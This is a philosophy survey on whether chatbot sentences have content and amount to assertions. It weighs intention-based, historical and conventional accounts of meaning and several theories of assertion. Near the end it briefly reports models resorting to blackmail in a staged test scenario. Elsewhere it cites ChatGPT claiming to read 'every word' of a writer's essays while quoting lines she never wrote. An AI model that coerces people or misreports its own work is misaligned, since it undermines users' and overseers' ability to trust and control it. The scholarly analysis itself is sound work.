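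Asvin G. and Lindsey also inserted openings such as "Haggis is" into Llama-3.1-70B's answers and asked the model whether its answer had been prefilled. In five subject areas where it usually detected the insertion, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced its stored states for the request with those for "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. They infer that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. However, the replacement also in effect changes the question. "Haggis is" is a natural way to begin a description of haggis, so the model may only be checking whether the answer suits the question.

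There are other reasons to treat such reports with caution. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models could detect that researchers had injected a concept but could not identify it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes that models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether they detect tampering, so the benchmark alters their answers and checks whether they react without being asked. People are an imperfect standard too, since speakers in Lind and colleagues' study took words they hadn't said to be their own.

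### From a planned word to a planned proposition

The "accountant" features appear to meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an implicit intention, since they represent something and help explain the words that follow. The definition doesn't require latent planning, because a state for "Austin" that later produces "Austin" is already a representation connected to behaviour, whether or not it influences the "is" in between.

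However, a speaker intends to assert that p only if a thought that p explains their words. The word "accountant" isn't true or false, and a state that favours words ending in "-ight" concerns only their sound. A model could also plan the words "West 4th Street" and then produce either "The F train stops at West 4th Street" or "The F train doesn't stop at West 4th Street", so the same plan is compatible with opposite propositions.

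When an answer is short, though, the question may already have supplied the rest of its content. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice of noun determines which proposition the finished sentence would ordinarily express, so a state that selects "accountant" because of "financial records" settles the only part of the content still open. Similarly, when someone asks Sita which train to take, she only has to settle on "the F".

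For longer answers, stronger evidence would be a state that differs according to whether the train stops there and that produces the matching answer in several wordings and languages. Changing that state should change all those answers together. The experiment with "small" and "hot" did this for a single concept in three languages, and Meng and colleagues changed answers to related prompts by editing stored facts. Neither result shows that a whole proposition is settled before a model starts to word it, but both make it hard to maintain premise 4's claim that no state with the relevant content ever underlies a model's words.

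## Whether a sentence needs an intention behind it to have content

If no intention to express a proposition lies behind a model's words (premise 4), and content requires such an intention (premise 3a), then the words have no content. Premise 4 alone does not establish this.

Nobody in this dispute thinks that marks have meaning just because of their shape. Koch says in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that if a random letter generator printed "Kripke was a philosopher", the result would not even be a sentence of English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take a similar view of the ant's trail in the sand. So a sentence's origin affects whether it has content. The dispute is over what that origin must include, which might be an intention, a certain way of selecting words, or a connection to people who used the words before.

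### Bats, glasses and a tall five-year-old

Either the speaker's intention or the surroundings might determine which sense of "bat" a sentence uses. To separate these, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which they conflict. Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that judgment is right, her intention determined the sense of "bat", even though the object, the audience's assumption and the more natural reading all favoured the other sense.

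They allow an exception. Suppose Sita overhears the sentence without learning which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report takes its content from the first speaker's intention, and she may not know what that content is. They think people rarely use ambiguous words this way, but an opponent could say that language models always do.

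Pronouns raise a similar problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, so there are four readings. The most natural reading is that Maya was wearing her own glasses, but a reader who knows that Sita can't see far without hers will take "She" to mean Sita. "Malik is quite tall" leaves out a comparison class. If Malik is five and 130 cm tall, he is tall for his age but short for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention selects one proposition from the candidates. If a model without intentions produced these sentences, there would be no fact about which proposition each one expressed.

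But a sentence that could express any of four propositions still differs from one that means nothing. On all four readings, Sita saw Maya and one of them was wearing red glasses, so the sentence is false if neither was. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has little ambiguity to resolve. To cover every sentence, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their general argument that an intention must determine which conventions apply, as with "boot" in Canada and Britain.

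They also concede an exception for "tall", whose content they say is undetermined unless the model is relying on the user's prompt. Chatbots nearly always have a prompt to rely on. If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the model outputs "Malik is quite tall", the question supplies the comparison class. If a question can do this for "tall", it could seemingly also settle the sense of "bat" or the variety of English.

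Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a user who asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot that outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". They say there is no fact about what "bat" means here. On their view, the sentence has only an ersatz, or pretended, meaning, and readers choose the reading that is most likely to teach them something. A reader who thought of sports equipment would have chosen poorly but would not have misunderstood the sentence, though most users would surely call that a misunderstanding.

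On this account, path-dependence bears on sentence content only as evidence about whether the model has the required intention.

### Saying what nobody meant

Stone and Stojnić attack premise 3a with examples of people whose sentences say something they didn't intend. In one, a speaker means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. Her sentence is false, and she would lose a point for it in a quiz, even though she never intended to use the word "rats".

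In another example, a doctor wants a patient named Mary to get her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, which reads four, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Stone and Stojnić also imagine the doctor sending the nurse a text meant for his child, about a test at four o'clock. The nurse may be wrong about what the doctor meant, but not about the content of the message.

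These examples refute premise 3a as worded, because it requires an intention to express the very proposition that the sentence expresses. But a defender can point out that all these speakers intended something. The doctor intended to give an instruction in English, and perhaps also to talk about whoever was in Room 9. The examples therefore don't show that words could have content if nobody had intended anything. The defender can weaken the premise to require only some communicative intention, but then has to explain what that intention contributes when the content comes from elsewhere.

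Stone and Stojnić think a sentence's content comes from which words it contains and the conventions that govern them. People store words in a mental lexicon, and a speaker produces whichever word their speech system selects, whether or not they wanted it. Two speakers use the same word if their stored items go back to the same coining. "Racket" meaning sports equipment and "racket" meaning noise are different words, because the first goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the second started in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. The account also implies, as expected, that Sita's sentence was false, because she mistakenly selected the word for the mammal.

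Stone and Stojnić argue that a trained model does something similar. Training produces one kind of internal state for "racket" when it appears near "tennis" and "serve", and another when it appears near "din" and "banging", which fits the evidence that models represent word senses separately. When the model later produces the word, its state connects the output to one of the two histories. The model doesn't have to follow the conventions of English on purpose. Stone and Stojnić compare it to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although the program doesn't intend to obey the rules.

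For pronouns, Stone and Stojnić propose rules that depend on how sentences connect. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the second clause describes a result of the first. If the clauses describe parallel events, "him" is Stanley, because the pronoun takes its referent from the matching grammatical position. To argue that listeners don't simply work out whom the speaker had in mind, they cite the linguist Andrew Kehler's example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Thatcher is the only woman mentioned, and the sentence would make good sense if "her" referred to her. Yet people hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", and the sentence still sounds wrong if the speaker immediately explains that they meant Thatcher. A rule would explain this better than guesses about the speaker's intentions.

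The rules only partly resolve who "she" is in the red glasses example. If the second sentence explains how Sita managed to see so far, "she" is Sita, and if it describes what Sita saw, "she" is Maya. But something still has to determine which connection holds between the sentences. Stone and Stojnić treat the alternatives as two different structures that share the same words, which moves the ambiguity from the pronoun to the structure. We would need evidence from the surrounding text or from the model's internal states to tell which structure a model has produced.

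On this account, path-dependence makes little difference to a sentence's content. Stone and Stojnić imagine three systems that produce the same dialogue. People write the first system's replies, the second pastes together and paraphrases retrieved passages, and the third is a real chatbot. The sentences have the same content in each case because all three systems select words with the right histories and arrange them coherently.

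There may be an exception when a model produces an ambiguous word before anything has settled its sense. Suppose a story opens with "A bat". The probability of "bat" covers continuations about animals and continuations about cricket, and randomly sampling the word doesn't settle which sense it has. If the next words are "flapped its wings", the sense becomes clear, but only after "bat" has been produced. The philosopher Eliot Michaelson has defended futurism, the view that later events can help determine what a word referred to. If futurism is right, path-dependence helps give "bat" its sense, because the later tokens have to fit the earlier ones.

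None of this assumes that the chatbot has a communicative intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have any, partly because a reward model may favour a word regardless of what it conveys. Forming an intention also normally commits an agent to an outcome and rules out some later choices, and it isn't clear that training a system to maximise a score produces such commitments. In addition, the scores reflect the average preferences of paid raters rather than the mind of the particular user. So they can accept premise 4 and still reject the conclusion that the sentences have no content.

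They also argue that people who call a chatbot's outputs false are assuming that those outputs have content. For example, when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, it output that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that such outputs are false as people naturally interpret them, so this argument mainly shows that their view makes ordinary criticism more roundabout.

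### Names with histories

Other opponents start from names. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers that goes back to the original naming, even if the current speaker knows almost nothing about the bearer. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to models. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy first reads about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano on an unreliable web page that credits him with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. When she repeats the claim, she still refers to Peano and says something false about him, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can get names in the same way, because its training text consists of words that people have already used meaningfully.

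Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke himself required someone who hears a name to intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Otherwise a person who liked the sound of "Napoleon" and gave the name to a pet aardvark would still be talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy has something more specific, a concept of Peano that she formed when she read the page and that explains her use of his name.

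Kripke's example has other explanations, though. Stone and Stojnić say that the aardvark's name is a new word with an old spelling, which is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both the emperor and the aardvark. Koch assumes that models have no mental states like ours but argues that training still passes on the reference of names to them. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses the philosopher Emma Borg's point that people may need intentions to establish a convention but not each time they follow it. This seems the best answer to Kripke's requirement, since it explains why intentions matter to language without requiring one behind every sentence.

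Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts Mandelkern and Linzen's argument on grounds other than intentions, arguing that a term's history doesn't generally determine what it refers to.

If history does determine reference, path-dependence can't remove that reference, because the history of the name "Peano" was complete before the model started its answer. One run may credit Peano with Gödel's proof and another may credit Gödel, but the false answer is still about Peano, like Lucy's mistake.

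Names with many bearers are harder. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever propose that a system's name for something can refer to the "dominant causal source" of the information it received in training, meaning the object from which most of that information ultimately came. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. Either none of them is the dominant source, or a famous boxer is, in which case a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. They add that effects don't generally represent their causes, so a causal link between a person and a vector isn't enough for the vector to represent that person.

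The objection works against a rule that gives each spelling one referent, but it is weaker if the referent can depend on the conversation. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both named Samuel, who share an e-mail account and receive automated messages from the same bank. Each message addressed to "Samuel" is about one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The customer's form and the bank's records determine which man it is about. A chatbot that draws on Muhammad's account could refer to him in a similar way.

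*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies, however, that models join Kripke's chains, because training treats human texts only as data about sequences of words. It says instead that the output gets its meaning from the designers' intentions, much as a thermostat can display a true statement about the temperature because someone built it to do so. Part of its evidence is ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak support. This view also has trouble when two teams build the same model for different purposes, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat with users. Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that it would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. If meaning does come from the designers' intentions, path-dependence again makes no difference, provided the system does what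 they built it to do.

Cappelen and Dever also suggest interpreting a system in whatever way gives the interpreter the most knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use nearly the same rule to choose an ersatz meaning, so both sides would read the chatbot's "bat" as the animal. They disagree about whether the rule reveals the content or only guides a useful pretence. Lederman and Mahowald give a reason to doubt that it reveals content. Suppose a species of frog evolved a croak that sounds like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would not be an English word. Path-dependence makes no difference under this rule either, except where inconsistent answers leave the interpreter with less to learn.

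### Copies and new sentences

Even if every word in a model's output refers to something, the sentence as a whole might have no content. Lederman and Mahowald discuss this problem while defending the view that models resemble libraries and printing presses, which pass on meaning that people created. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. But language models also produce new sentences, whose meaning can't come from copying whole sentences.

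Lederman and Mahowald compare language models with much simpler text generators. A unigram model draws each word separately from its training text. It could produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", and each word would keep its meaning because the model copied it from that text. But only chance put the words together, so they judge that the sentence lacks the "glue" that joins words into a statement, and means nothing. A bigram model chooses each word based only on the one before. If it produces "Shakespeare wrote plays", the first word is connected to the last only through "wrote".

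| Generator | What each new word depends on | Lederman and Mahowald's verdict on its new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram model | No earlier word | Meaningful words, meaningless sentence |
| Bigram model | The previous word | Perhaps meaningful phrases, probably no meaningful long sentences |
| Large language model | All the text so far | Meaningful |

On the account in the third column, greater path-dependence helps to give a sentence content, because when a system produces one token at a time, the influence of earlier tokens on later ones holds the sentence together. Path-dependence isn't enough by itself, though. Lederman and Mahowald also require the model to be causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Their rough test is whether the model reliably produces intelligible text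 when trained on intelligible text, and gibberish when trained on gibberish. The units can be any size, so a model that worked with single letters could pass if it reliably produced real words and sentences.

As the temperature rises without limit, the softmax formula brings every token closer to equal probability, whatever came before. In the limit, path-dependence disappears, and any sentence the model produced would be a fluke, like a sentence from the unigram model. At ordinary temperatures, the earlier text still strongly influences the next token.

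Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but only because the copier preserves what the author intended. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what her text means, while a photograph of the ant's trail means no more than the trail. They then pose a dilemma about whether understanding a text requires agreeing with its producer about what it means. If it doesn't, intelligibility is too easy, because a reader could give any marks an ersatz meaning by interpreting them by the conventions of some possible language. If it does, nobody can understand a model's output, because the model has no interpretation to agree with.

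The first half of the dilemma doesn't quite apply to Lederman and Mahowald's view. They mean intelligibility in English, which most strings of marks don't have. They also don't claim that intelligibility is sufficient for meaning. They say that the wind could form an intelligible sentence in the sand that means nothing, because the wind lacks the causal connection to meaningful text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye challenge that connection too. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but completely different meanings. If the English* training text had the same statistics as the English text, a model trained on either would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that the model responds to statistics and not to meaning.

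This is a good argument against the claim that the model's internal workings alone determine what its words mean. Grindrod similarly points out that a model could learn to predict text in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. But the English* argument doesn't count against the view that a model's words inherit their meaning from its training text. A photocopier would produce the same marks from a page of English* as from an identical page of English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. The natural conclusion is that the sentences of the model trained on English have English meanings and those of the model trained on English* have English* meanings. The training text means something different in English*, but English* speakers can still understand it, so the example doesn't test the sensitivity that Lederman and Mahowald describe.

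*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* considers a model that came into existence by accident as an exact duplicate of a real one, but with no training on human text, and argues that its outputs would express no truths. The duplicate would sample tokens in the same path-dependent way as the original, so on this view a difference in content can't come from how the two generate text.

New names are harder to explain by inherited meaning. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them. It came up with "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, worked with the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no earlier text used it for him. One explanation they consider is that the model has beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers would accept this if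 attributing them to the model explains its behaviour well enough.

Stone and Stojnić think the description is enough to determine whom the text is about. They imagine a person who gives the same description while thinking of Paul Barras, another figure of the Revolution, and being mistaken about his life. The text would still be about Robespierre. Path-dependence can affect the text's content here. If the model produced the name "Marion Starlight" before anything had determined which person to describe, different later draws could have made the name refer to someone else. But once the description is complete, readers can identify its subject as they would if a person had written it.

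### Words that keep their jobs

Grindrod thinks much of the discussion has wrongly relied on theories of mental content, which explain what makes a thought or perception about something. He doubts that a model trained only to predict text meets their conditions. Theories of linguistic content explain what makes words meaningful, and he argues that models can meet the conditions of some of these theories without having thoughts.

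Gareth Evans held that each name belongs to a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers of the practice know the bearer directly and can add information. Consumers, such as everyone who now talks about Aristotle, rely on what others have passed on. Grindrod regards language models as consumers only. This explains why the models depend on people, and it does not imply that their words are meaningless. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops that requirement.

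The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, is that people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for speakers and listeners. Statements, for example, often give listeners true beliefs. On this theory, a word on a page is meaningful if its usual function helps explain why it is there. The function of "bat" helps explain why a language model produces the word in answer to a question about flying mammals, because the model learned from texts in which people used it for that purpose, whereas it has nothing to do with why an ant crawled in a certain pattern. Grindrod thinks a bigram model captures too little of this history to qualify. Here too, the influence of a long stretch of earlier text counts in a model's favour, though the words get their content from the history of their use.

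Grindrod admits that words such as "that" remain a problem. Philosophers who reject intentions often appeal instead to gestures, tone of voice or what is visible nearby, and a language model has little access to any of these. Grindrod suggests a compromise based on work by Michaelson and Ethan Nowak, who argue that a word like "that" can have more than one content on the same occasion. In the doctor's instruction, "she" would have one content that depends on the doctor's thoughts and refers to Mary, and another that depends on what was publicly available and refers to Jane. Premise 3a would then be true of the first kind of content and false of the second. A model without intentions could produce only the second kind, but that would be enough for "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to be true.

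## Which theories of assertion the argument touches

Even if the history of the words is enough to give a model's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" its ordinary content, the model may not have asserted anything, just as someone who asserts a conditional doesn't assert its "if" clause. According to premise 3b, a model asserts a proposition only if an intention to put that proposition forward as true explains its words. Philosophers have proposed several theories of assertion, and whether the premise is right depends on which theory is correct.

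### Four accounts of assertion

One group of theories defines assertion by the speaker's intentions. On Paul Grice's 1957 account, as summarised in Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), the speaker intends to produce a belief in a hearer, intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for forming the belief. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish (1979) hold that a speaker asserts that p by expressing a belief that p and an intention that the hearer believe it too. On their account, a speaker expresses an attitude by intending the hearer to take the speaker's words as a reason to think the speaker has it, so a liar can express a belief without holding it.

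A model could violate this condition when random sampling settles the content of what it says. If the model in the Australian example gave "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal probability after "The capital is", no intention to convey one city rather than the other could explain its answer. The hurried speakers who began to answer while still adding differed, because their arithmetic explained the number they eventually said.

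When the model assigns a high probability to "Canberra", something in the network explains the answer, but we can't tell from the sampling procedure whether it is an intention.

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), defines assertion by the rule that one should assert something only if one knows it. Other philosophers replace knowledge with belief, justified belief or truth. Williamson supports his version with lotteries. Someone who says "Your ticket didn't win" based only on the odds, before hearing the result, is open to criticism even if the ticket did lose, but they have still made an assertion. Likewise, if a model's "Canberra" was a lucky draw between two equally likely cities, the model presumably didn't know the answer. It would have broken Williamson's rule, which it could do only by asserting something.

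The rule also has to apply to the model. Some philosophers think a speaker must understand the rule or intend to be bound by it. Neither condition concerns how the speaker picks words. Even if the chess program in Stone and Stojnić's comparison picked its openings at random, the rules of chess would still apply to every move.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom argues that asserting something means taking responsibility for it. The speaker owes reasons if someone challenges the claim, and others may repeat it on the speaker's authority. Williams and Bayne list related expectations, including that speakers won't contradict themselves a moment later and will retract a claim that turns out to be unsupported. A language model can meet these expectations only because it is path-dependent. If its later tokens didn't depend on its earlier ones, it couldn't defend or withdraw anything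 it had said. Chance can make it fail to meet them, but people also fail to keep their commitments. Brandom distinguishes following a norm from merely behaving in a regular way, and a sceptic could say that models do only the latter. The same objection would apply to a machine that produced whole sentences without any randomness.

Robert Stalnaker (1978) treats an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, which is roughly what everyone in a conversation accepts. Let C be the set of possible worlds compatible with the common ground, and let p be the asserted proposition, again treated as a set of worlds. If nobody objects to the assertion, the new set is

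C′ = C ∩ p

When a stranger asks Sita whether the F train stops at West 4th Street, C contains worlds in which it does and worlds in which it doesn't. If she says that it does and the stranger accepts this, only the first kind remain. The proposal concerns the finished sentence, however the speaker arrived at it, just as someone chairing a meeting who draws one of two motions from a hat still puts that motion to the meeting. But Stalnaker's account requires a speaker to keep track of the common ground. For a chatbot, this depends on its sensitivity to the conversation so far, which includes path-dependence.

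| Account | What asserting p requires | What word-by-word sampling could do |
|---|---|---|
| Grice; Bach and Harnish | Certain intentions about the hearer's beliefs | Violate the condition when a draw settles the content |
| Williamson | Being subject to the rule "assert only what you know" | Make an assertion improper, but not prevent it |
| Brandom | Taking responsibility for p | Make the speaker break a commitment, but not prevent one |
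| Stalnaker | Proposing to add p to the common ground | Determine which proposal the speaker makes |

Premise 3b therefore needs a theory of the first kind. Even then, path-dependence and chance count against only some of a model's outputs.

### Opposite answers from separate runs

A user asks a chatbot whether the F train stops at West 4th Street, and it says yes. The user then repeats the question word for word in a new conversation and is told no. On their ordinary readings, the two answers contradict each other. But a speaker has contradicted itself only if it gave both answers.

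Suppose a model answers yes to a question in one conversation and no to the same question in another. If the model is the speaker, it has contradicted itself. But the speaker might instead be the instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. Then two speakers disagree, and neither has been inconsistent. Philosophers face the same choice when they ask whose beliefs a model's answers would express.

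At least one answer breaks Williamson's knowledge rule, however many speakers there are, because knowledge requires truth. If the rule required only belief, two speakers with different beliefs could both comply. For Stalnaker, each conversation has its own common ground, so each answer can be added to the common ground of its own conversation. Accepting both answers within a single conversation would leave no possible worlds, because C ∩ p ∩ not-p is empty.

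Whether a model can retract an answer also depends on whether the speaker is the model or the instance. In the first conversation, the user can object that the subway map shows no such stop, and the model can withdraw its answer, which is still in the text, by replying that it was mistaken. The second conversation has no record of that answer, but the user could paste it in, and the model might then output "That answer was wrong". If the model is the speaker in both conversations, it has retracted its own claim. If each instance is a separate speaker, the second has only denied what the first said. Similarly, a clerk can't retract another clerk's assertion unless she has the authority to speak for the transit company.

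When a user presses a "regenerate" button, the program removes the first answer from the text and generates a new one without it. The new answer therefore does not retract the first, even if the two contradict each other.

Chance can also affect whether a model retracts a claim when someone challenges it. A model that retracted its claims after every objection, good or bad, would be a poor candidate for Brandom's kind of responsibility, because its retractions wouldn't depend on reasons. According to Williams and Bayne, advanced chatbots defend and retract their claims impressively well, though far from perfectly.

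If a chatbot's wrong answer makes a user miss an appointment, someone should perhaps be held responsible. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as representatives of people doesn't settle who is responsible, and that the chatbot itself seems the best candidate. This leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak and broadening the notion of responsibility.

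### Accounts written for chatbots

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. Chatbots exist in their present form partly because their outputs are often informative. They appear to switch between different uses of language, such as stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. They also explain and defend what they have said. Critics object that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't reason about other minds, or don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

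Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, develop the objection about norms. They hold that to make assertions, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first, but they fail the second. Both produce text by the same loop of prediction and sampling, so path-dependence can't explain why only the fine-tuned models would have outputs with a descriptive function.

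On Butlin and Viebahn's account, a speaker can be sanctioned only if others track its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users can track a chatbot's accuracy and consistency, and human ratings influence its behaviour during fine-tuning. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot, since that would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. They compare it to a thermometer that has a button for reporting errors and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer meets the first two conditions but doesn't seem to assert anything.

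Path-dependence and chance matter here only indirectly. They can lead a chatbot to give conflicting answers about the F train, which damages its credibility and gives users grounds to sanction it. Whether the chatbot has anything to lose from a sanction is a separate question.

Another approach is to credit the assertion to a person. In Philip Nickel's example, a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour is responsible for the request she makes. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot has no clear counterpart to the father. Sampling makes this problem worse because the chatbot can say both that the train stops at West 4th Street and that it doesn't. The company can hardly have meant both, and nobody there chose the answer or read it before the user did. A company could endorse every output in advance, as a police department might do with a system that issues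 traffic fines, but it would then contradict itself whenever its chatbot did.

Williams and Bayne also use a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If the chatbot only passes on someone else's words, the account leaves out how much the chatbot does itself. If it has the freedom of a spokesperson, it makes assertions of its own about what the company thinks, and all the original objections apply again.

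Mallory (2023) suggests that people who talk to chatbots take part in a game of make-believe, in which the chatbot is a character who asserts things. People can still learn from the game, as scientists learn from models and instruments. On this view, the two conversations about the F train are like two stories, so they don't contradict each other. Williams and Bayne reply that fictionalism treats chatbots as different from calculators only in how well they support the pretence.

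Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", she is doing something like asserting, though she may not fully understand her words or keep track of what her listener believes. Williams and Bayne think chatbots likewise have some features of assertion, or have them to a limited degree. For example, they cite experiments by Todd and colleagues, who found internal states that represent tasks such as naming a country's capital. Altering the states could start or interrupt the task, so these states may play part of the role of intentions.

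A graded view of assertion fits the effects of sampling well, because a chatbot can be more or less consistent. But it doesn't settle whether a chatbot that has told a user something about the F train owes them a retraction.

### Denials on other grounds

Some philosophers who deny that chatbots perform speech acts would still deny it if chatbots chose whole sentences without any randomness. Williams and Bayne count Reto Gubelmann among them. Gubelmann argues that speaking is a kind of action, and that action requires intentions and therefore goals of one's own. He bases this on Immanuel Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. Even a single-celled organism strives to maintain itself, while a watch has only the purpose its maker gave it.

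Gubelmann illustrates the difference with a chatbot that gives hopeless advice on hunting deer. A person who gave such advice might be incompetent or might want to protect the deer. Gubelmann thinks it makes no sense to ask which is true of a chatbot, because a chatbot can only malfunction. His argument would apply equally to a program that built sentences from handwritten rules. The argument is weakest where it infers whose goal something is from where the goal came from. Natural selection gave animals their drive to survive, yet Gubelmann still counts that drive as theirs.

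In 2026, Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, based a different argument on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Church records from Murcia in Spain for 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The likely explanation is that droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, where do(prayer) means making people pray rather than observing that they do,

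P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

Statistics about which events occur together can't distinguish this explanation from the hypothesis that prayer causes rain. Pearl concludes that a system can't learn causes from such statistics unless it starts with some causal assumptions.

Tiehen applies this to language models and infers that they have no understanding of causes. He adds that understanding minds means having a causal theory of them, in which beliefs and desires produce actions. Without such a theory, a model has no concept of belief, so it can't intend to produce a belief in someone by getting them to recognise its intention. He grants that the model's sentence "It is raining" has its conventional meaning, and takes no stand on whether models have other intentions. He admits that his argument may fail against theories on which a speaker can express a belief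 without having the concept of belief.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, which Tiehen takes from Pearl and other researchers dispute. Much of the text that models learn from describes experiments and their results. In later training, a model's own outputs also affect the scores it receives, which is closer to intervening than to observing. Tiehen also has to explain away models' good results on tests of reasoning about minds. In one study, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about sixth-order thoughts (what one person thinks another believes a third wants, and so on), compared with 82% for people. He suggests that models learn how words such as "belief" go together in text, without reasoning about beliefs.

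He accepts that there would be much better evidence against his view if models regularly lied or threatened blackmail to get what they wanted. Models did resort to blackmail in the test scenario that Macar and colleagues studied. This is the kind of evidence he asks for, although a staged scenario doesn't show that models behave this way regularly.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues on moral grounds that language models can't assert. On his account, cooperative speakers give proper weight to what their listener wants to know, which he calls discursive respect, and we owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us. We don't owe it to language models, so they can't be showing it to us. They therefore lack the ability to cooperate in this sense, which assertion requires.

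He also considers a reply on their behalf. A model might make "quasi-assertions", which transmit knowledge as human assertions do, provided that an internal information state reliably causes the words. If random sampling could easily have produced the opposite answer, the state didn't reliably cause the one the user read. The reply therefore works better for well-known facts, such as the capital of Spain, than for obscure ones.

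Some theorists suspect that the theories of assertion are at fault. Gvoždiak (2025) argues in *Pragmatics beyond humans* that Gricean theories rely on assumptions about human speakers that fit predictive systems poorly. Cappelen and Dever similarly expect a less human-centred notion of assertion to fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever haven't developed such a notion or shown that it would be better than the existing ones.

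### Moore's paradox in twelve models

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts the first half represents herself as believing it, and in the second half she denies that she does. This problem doesn't arise if she is only reading the sentence aloud, so a system that understands assertion should treat asserting the sentence differently from reading it aloud.

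In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues reported the first test of this in language models in *Assertion and Belief*. They used 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings. "But I don't believe that" made it a Moorean sentence, "but that's okay" made it coherent, and "but it isn't" made it a contradiction. They told each model that a character, Robin, had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether what she said made sense. They tested eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without written reasoning.

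Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often, and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. The open models answered at temperature 1, so the pattern held despite the randomness in their outputs. It also held under most changes of wording.

In another version of the situation, a teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's sentence is "The side gate is closed". The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted a sentence in this setting than when Robin asserted it.

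| Robin's words | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting therefore had a much larger effect on the sentence Robin was reading than on the other sentences. Most of the models responded to the difference between reading and asserting, not only to the setting.

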